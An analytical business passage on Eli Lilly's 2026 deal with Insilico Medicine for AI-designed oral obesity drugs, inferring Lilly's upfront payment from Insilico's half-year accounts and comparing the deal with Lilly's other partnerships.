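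Lilly may also want a backup for orforglipron, but this reason was weaker by March 2026 than two years earlier. Orforglipron had already passed its large trials, so the risk of failure in development was mostly gone. A rare side effect could still appear once millions of people take it. A molecule with a different structure would help if orforglipron's structure caused the side effect, but not if activating the GLP-1 receptor did.

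Keeping the pill from competitors could have been worth the price even if Lilly never sold the drug. Mounjaro and Zepbound supplied 66% of Lilly's reported third-quarter revenue of $24.4 billion. Together they brought in roughly $175 million a day, more than the $115 million upfront payment for the whole Insilico deal. Competitors want such drugs too. Gardner (2026) reported in *Novo to pay Hengrui up to $2.6B for a once-weekly obesity pill* that Novo Nordisk had bought a challenger to Zepbound from the Chinese drugmaker Hengrui in September.

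However, this strategy has limits. Novo, Lilly's main competitor, still made a deal for another weekly pill six months after Lilly's purchase, so Lilly would have to keep buying to shut others out. It seems more likely that Lilly wants to develop the drug and sees keeping it from competitors as a bonus.

Lilly could also use the pill in combinations. Insilico said it had designed its GLP-1 drugs to work at low doses so that patients could take them with its other metabolic pills. Lilly has many drugs of its own to combine with a GLP-1 pill, including muvalaplin for patients who have both obesity and high Lp(a). But a fixed combination works best when both drugs follow the same schedule, so a weekly GLP-1 pill would need to be combined with another weekly drug.

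## April to December 2026: payments, progress and other partners

Lilly probably paid most or all of the $115 million due upfront by the end of June 2026, three months after signing. Neither company has confirmed this, but Insilico's half-year accounts are hard to explain otherwise. As of early December, no later payment or scientific result from the agreement is public.

### Insilico's first profit

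In the first half of 2026, Insilico Medicine made a net profit of $35.5 million, its first, after a loss of $19.2 million a year earlier. Revenue almost quadrupled, and customers in the United States accounted for 94% of the increase.

| | A year earlier, or at 31 December 2025 | First half of 2026, or at 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27.5 million | $106.3 million |
| Revenue from US customers | $21.9 million | $95.9 million |
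| Revenue from all other customers | $5.6 million | $10.4 million |
| Contract liabilities | $2.1 million | $29.2 million |
| Unpaid customer bills | $21.3 million | $4.5 million |

Insilico attributed the growth mainly to upfront payments. It named no customer in these unaudited accounts, so any figure for Lilly is an inference. Lilly is still the obvious source, because it was the only American drugmaker among the partners Insilico named for its 2026 drug deals. Servier is French, SK Biopharmaceuticals is South Korean, Takeda is Japanese and the others are Chinese.

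### How much Lilly had paid by June

A contract liability is money that a customer has paid for work the seller has not done yet. If a drugmaker pays $12 million in advance for a year of research, the seller can count only $3 million as revenue after three months. The other $9 million is a contract liability, which becomes revenue as the seller does the work.

Suppose Lilly had paid the full $115 million by 30 June. Insilico would have recorded all of it as either revenue or a contract liability, and the totals in its accounts limit how much could be in each:

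- Contract liabilities for all customers came to $29.2 million, so at least $85.8 million of Lilly's money was revenue.
- Revenue from US customers came to $95.9 million, so at least $19.1 million of Lilly's money was a contract liability. (This assumes that Insilico counted Lilly as a US customer, which it might not have done if it signed with a foreign subsidiary.)

On these assumptions, Insilico had booked 75% to 83% of the payment as revenue, and Lilly had supplied 81% to 90% of Insilico's revenue for the half-year. Without that revenue, Insilico would have lost roughly $50 million to $60 million, ignoring any costs of the Lilly work.

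Lilly can't have had a large unpaid bill at the end of June, because all of Insilico's customers together owed it only $4.5 million. Insilico normally gives customers 30 to 60 days to pay, and 93 days had passed since the announcement. Lilly may still not have paid the full upfront amount, as part of it may not have been due yet.

The cash figures are consistent with Lilly having made the full payment, but only just. Adding the rise in contract liabilities and the fall in unpaid bills to revenue suggests that customers paid Insilico about $150 million during the half-year. Around $22 million of that settled bills from 2025. If Lilly paid $115 million of the rest, other customers paid only about $14 million of it. That seems a little low, because Insilico also signed a deal with Servier in January for up to $32 million in upfront and near-term payments. Much of Servier's money may not have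 been due by June, or Lilly may have paid slightly less than the full amount by then.

Another check also suggests that the figure could be below $115 million. If Insilico's other US customers had brought in as much revenue as they did a year earlier, Lilly's share would have been about $74 million. Adding all contract liabilities raises that to only $103 million. The full $115 million is still the most likely figure, because Insilico's income from any one customer varies a lot from year to year, but $100 million would also fit the accounts.

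The split between revenue and contract liabilities also hints at how far the work has progressed. Insilico said its revenue from upfront payments depends partly on how far it has handed over the drugs it licenses out. If it had booked at least three-quarters of Lilly's payment as revenue by June, it had probably given Lilly most of the data and materials for the licensed drugs. The rest may be for the joint research, which will take years. That would support the view that Lilly paid mainly for the drugs.

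### Why Lilly's accounts do not settle the question

Lilly's filings contain no charge that can be matched to the deal. Eli Lilly's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $3.36 billion of acquired in-process research and development in the first half of the year, but lists only two of the deals behind that figure, Orna Therapeutics at $1.23 billion and Ajax Therapeutics at $909 million. The results release attached to Eli Lilly's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists only the same two.

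That leaves about $1.2 billion of charges without a named seller, $584 million in the first quarter and $634 million in the second. Either amount could include a $115 million charge. Lilly signed with Insilico two days before the first quarter ended and spent only $204 million in cash on such purchases that quarter, so it probably paid Insilico in the second. Lilly may also have recorded part of the money as an ordinary research expense, since the agreement includes joint research.

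The lack of a named charge is therefore not evidence that Lilly didn't pay. Lilly's revenue averaged $236 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the payment that probably gave Insilico its first profit was equal to about half a day of Lilly's revenue.

### No public milestone so far

Insilico Medicine listed several milestones that it and its partners had reached by mid-August 2026. It chose a preclinical candidate for the Chinese drugmaker Hisun eight months after the two companies signed their agreement. Stemline treated the first patient with a cancer drug it had licensed from Insilico, and TaiGen, a Taiwanese company, gave a licensed anaemia drug to its first volunteer. Insilico began human trials of ISM8969, the NLRP3 inhibitor it shares with Hygtia.

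None of these involved Lilly. Neither Lilly nor Insilico has since announced a milestone payment, a human trial or a research target under the March agreement.

This is about what one would expect so early. Insilico chose its new pain drug, ISM9528, as a preclinical candidate in July 2026 and hopes to apply to start human trials in the second quarter of 2027, nine to eleven months later. If the weekly GLP-1 pill became a candidate around the start of 2026 and Lilly works at the same pace, it would apply in late 2026. The handover could easily have added a few months. Drugmakers also don't have to announce these applications, so outsiders might first hear of the drug when Lilly registers a trial.

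The joint research should take longer. Insilico usually takes 12 to 18 months to produce a candidate, so the March agreement would produce its first new one between March and September 2027. The November 2025 collaboration could produce one between November 2026 and May 2027. If nothing from either agreement is public by the end of 2027, that would be only a mildly bad sign, because Insilico often keeps its partners' projects secret.

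### Possible money and actual money

On its August results call, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported 16 licensing and collaboration deals. It had realised $308 million from them by 30 June, about 3% of their combined headline value. Leah Liu, its head of capital markets, told investors that the company had "$10.6 billion more to capture in future milestones", plus royalties.

Liu's wording makes the remaining money sound much more certain than it is, and most of it will probably never arrive.

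Still, 3% understates how well the deals have gone so far, because many are too new to have reached a milestone. The headline value also includes a July deal with Takeda, which came after the date of the $308 million figure.

Lilly's payment makes a big difference to this comparison. If the $308 million includes the full $115 million, Lilly supplied 37% of all the money Insilico has realised from these deals. The other deals then brought in $193 million between them. Even if all of that came from agreements signed before 2026, which have a combined headline value of about $3.7 billion, it would be only about 5%. (Insilico did not say whether "realised" means cash received or revenue booked, which could change these percentages slightly.)

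### Insilico's case against selling software

Software sales made up 2.5% of Insilico's revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Insilico would need about 21 years to earn as much from software as from Lilly's upfront payment.

On the August call, Zhavoronkov blamed the market, not Insilico's products. He called the market for early drug discovery software "extremely tiny" and did not think companies could build a lasting business by selling AI models to drugmakers.

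He also said that general AI models are catching up. He expected the models from large AI companies to roughly match Insilico's in finding targets and in some other kinds of biology, where the work is largely data analysis. He said that in chemistry, many of them do not come close to Insilico's on hundreds of prediction tasks. He thought competitors would need at least a year and a half to catch up.

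The evidence for that lead in chemistry comes mostly from Insilico. Zhavoronkov said general models already outperformed on some tests of target discovery, including one based on the public database Open Targets, but not on Insilico's own tests. He admitted that the company is "a little biased". General models have also improved so quickly that an 18-month forecast could easily be wrong in either direction.

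Insilico has an interest in saying that the value is in drugs, since 97% of its revenue comes from drug discovery. On the same call, Zhavoronkov complained that investors give higher valuations to private competitors that have produced fewer drugs. He also has a commercial reason to talk about the gaps in general models, because Insilico has begun charging AI companies to train and test their models on drug discovery tasks through a service called MMAI Gym.

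Liu attributed the 34% growth in software revenue to this new service. Sales of ordinary subscriptions, like the one Lilly bought in 2023, may therefore have grown little, if at all.

Zhavoronkov is right about Insilico's own business, but he probably exaggerates how small the market is. Schrödinger, an American company that sells chemistry software to drugmakers, earned about $180 million from software in 2024, more than 30 times Insilico's current annual rate. Part of Insilico's problem may therefore be that customers prefer other programs. Even so, Schrödinger's annual software revenue was less than Lilly earns in a day.

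If Zhavoronkov is right about target discovery, Lilly loses little by using other tools for it. Lilly can use general models with its own unpublished data, and under the March agreement it already selects the targets for the joint research. Insilico's main contribution to that research is designing molecules, where it has a stronger claim to be ahead.

### Insilico's other partners

Insilico signed several other large deals in 2026, and nothing the companies have disclosed suggests that Lilly could have stopped it.

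| Partner | Signed or announced | Subject | Early payments | Headline value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servier | January 2026 | Cancer | Up to $32 million | Up to $888 million |
| Lilly | March 2026 | Preclinical oral drugs and joint research | $115 million | Up to about $2.75 billion |
| SK Biopharmaceuticals | June 2026 | Immune disorders of the nervous system | Up to $18 million | Over $2.5 billion |
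| Takeda | July 2026 | Drug discovery | About $60 million | About $600 million |

Lilly's early payment of $115 million was due on signing, while the figures in the other three rows also include later payments that Insilico expects fairly soon. Takeda's early payments are about 10% of its deal's headline value, more than twice Lilly's share, so the deal is better for Insilico than its modest total suggests. SK Biopharmaceuticals' early payments are less than 1% of its deal's headline value, and it will pay only single-digit royalties.

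Most of these deals are in fields where Lilly is not an obvious competitor, but some of Insilico's other work overlaps with Lilly's main business. It is working with Qilu on heart and metabolic disease, and on the August call it said it planned to nominate more obesity drugs in the second half of the year. It nominated one, ISM1354, in September. Lilly's exclusive licence evidently does not cover obesity as a whole.

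By August 2026, Insilico had worked with 14 of the world's 20 largest drugmakers. It told investors that it had become more selective about partners and no longer wanted to sell its most promising drugs cheaply. It can afford to wait because its $585 million in cash and similar holdings would cover more than four years of operating expenses at the current rate, even with no revenue. A good part of that money came from Lilly's payment, which may have raised the price Lilly would have to pay for Insilico's next drug.

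### Lilly's other sources of drugs and AI

Lilly has many alternatives to Insilico. It trains its own models, offers some of them to smaller companies through TuneLab and is building computing capacity with Nvidia. It also has a licensing agreement with Nimbus Therapeutics for oral obesity drugs, which could compete with Insilico's GLP-1 pill for Lilly's money and attention.

Several of Lilly's other partners use AI to design kinds of drugs that Insilico is not known for. Lilly's agreement with Profluent, which designs proteins, is worth up to $2.25 billion, nearly as much as its agreement with Insilico. In September, *Computational Biology Enters the Clinic* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reported that Lilly was also investing in AI drug discovery through Absci, which designs antibodies.

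Lilly spends far more on buying whole companies. In June, Lanier (2026) described the scale of this buying in *Lilly’s GLP-1 windfall fuels M&A ‘land grab’ across 10 deals, $25B*. In July, Lilly bought three more companies, which work on infectious diseases, for up to $3.9 billion.

The purchase of Ajax is the most useful comparison with the Insilico deal. Ajax designed its main drug, a pill for blood cancers, with Schrödinger, so the drug also came partly from computational chemistry. It was already in Phase I trials, and Lilly recorded a charge of $909 million for it, almost eight times what it agreed to pay Insilico upfront for a group of preclinical drugs and a research programme. Lilly was willing to pay much more for a computer-designed drug that had reached human trials, and none of the drugs it licensed from Insilico is publicly known to have reached that stage, although different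 diseases and terms explain some of the gap.
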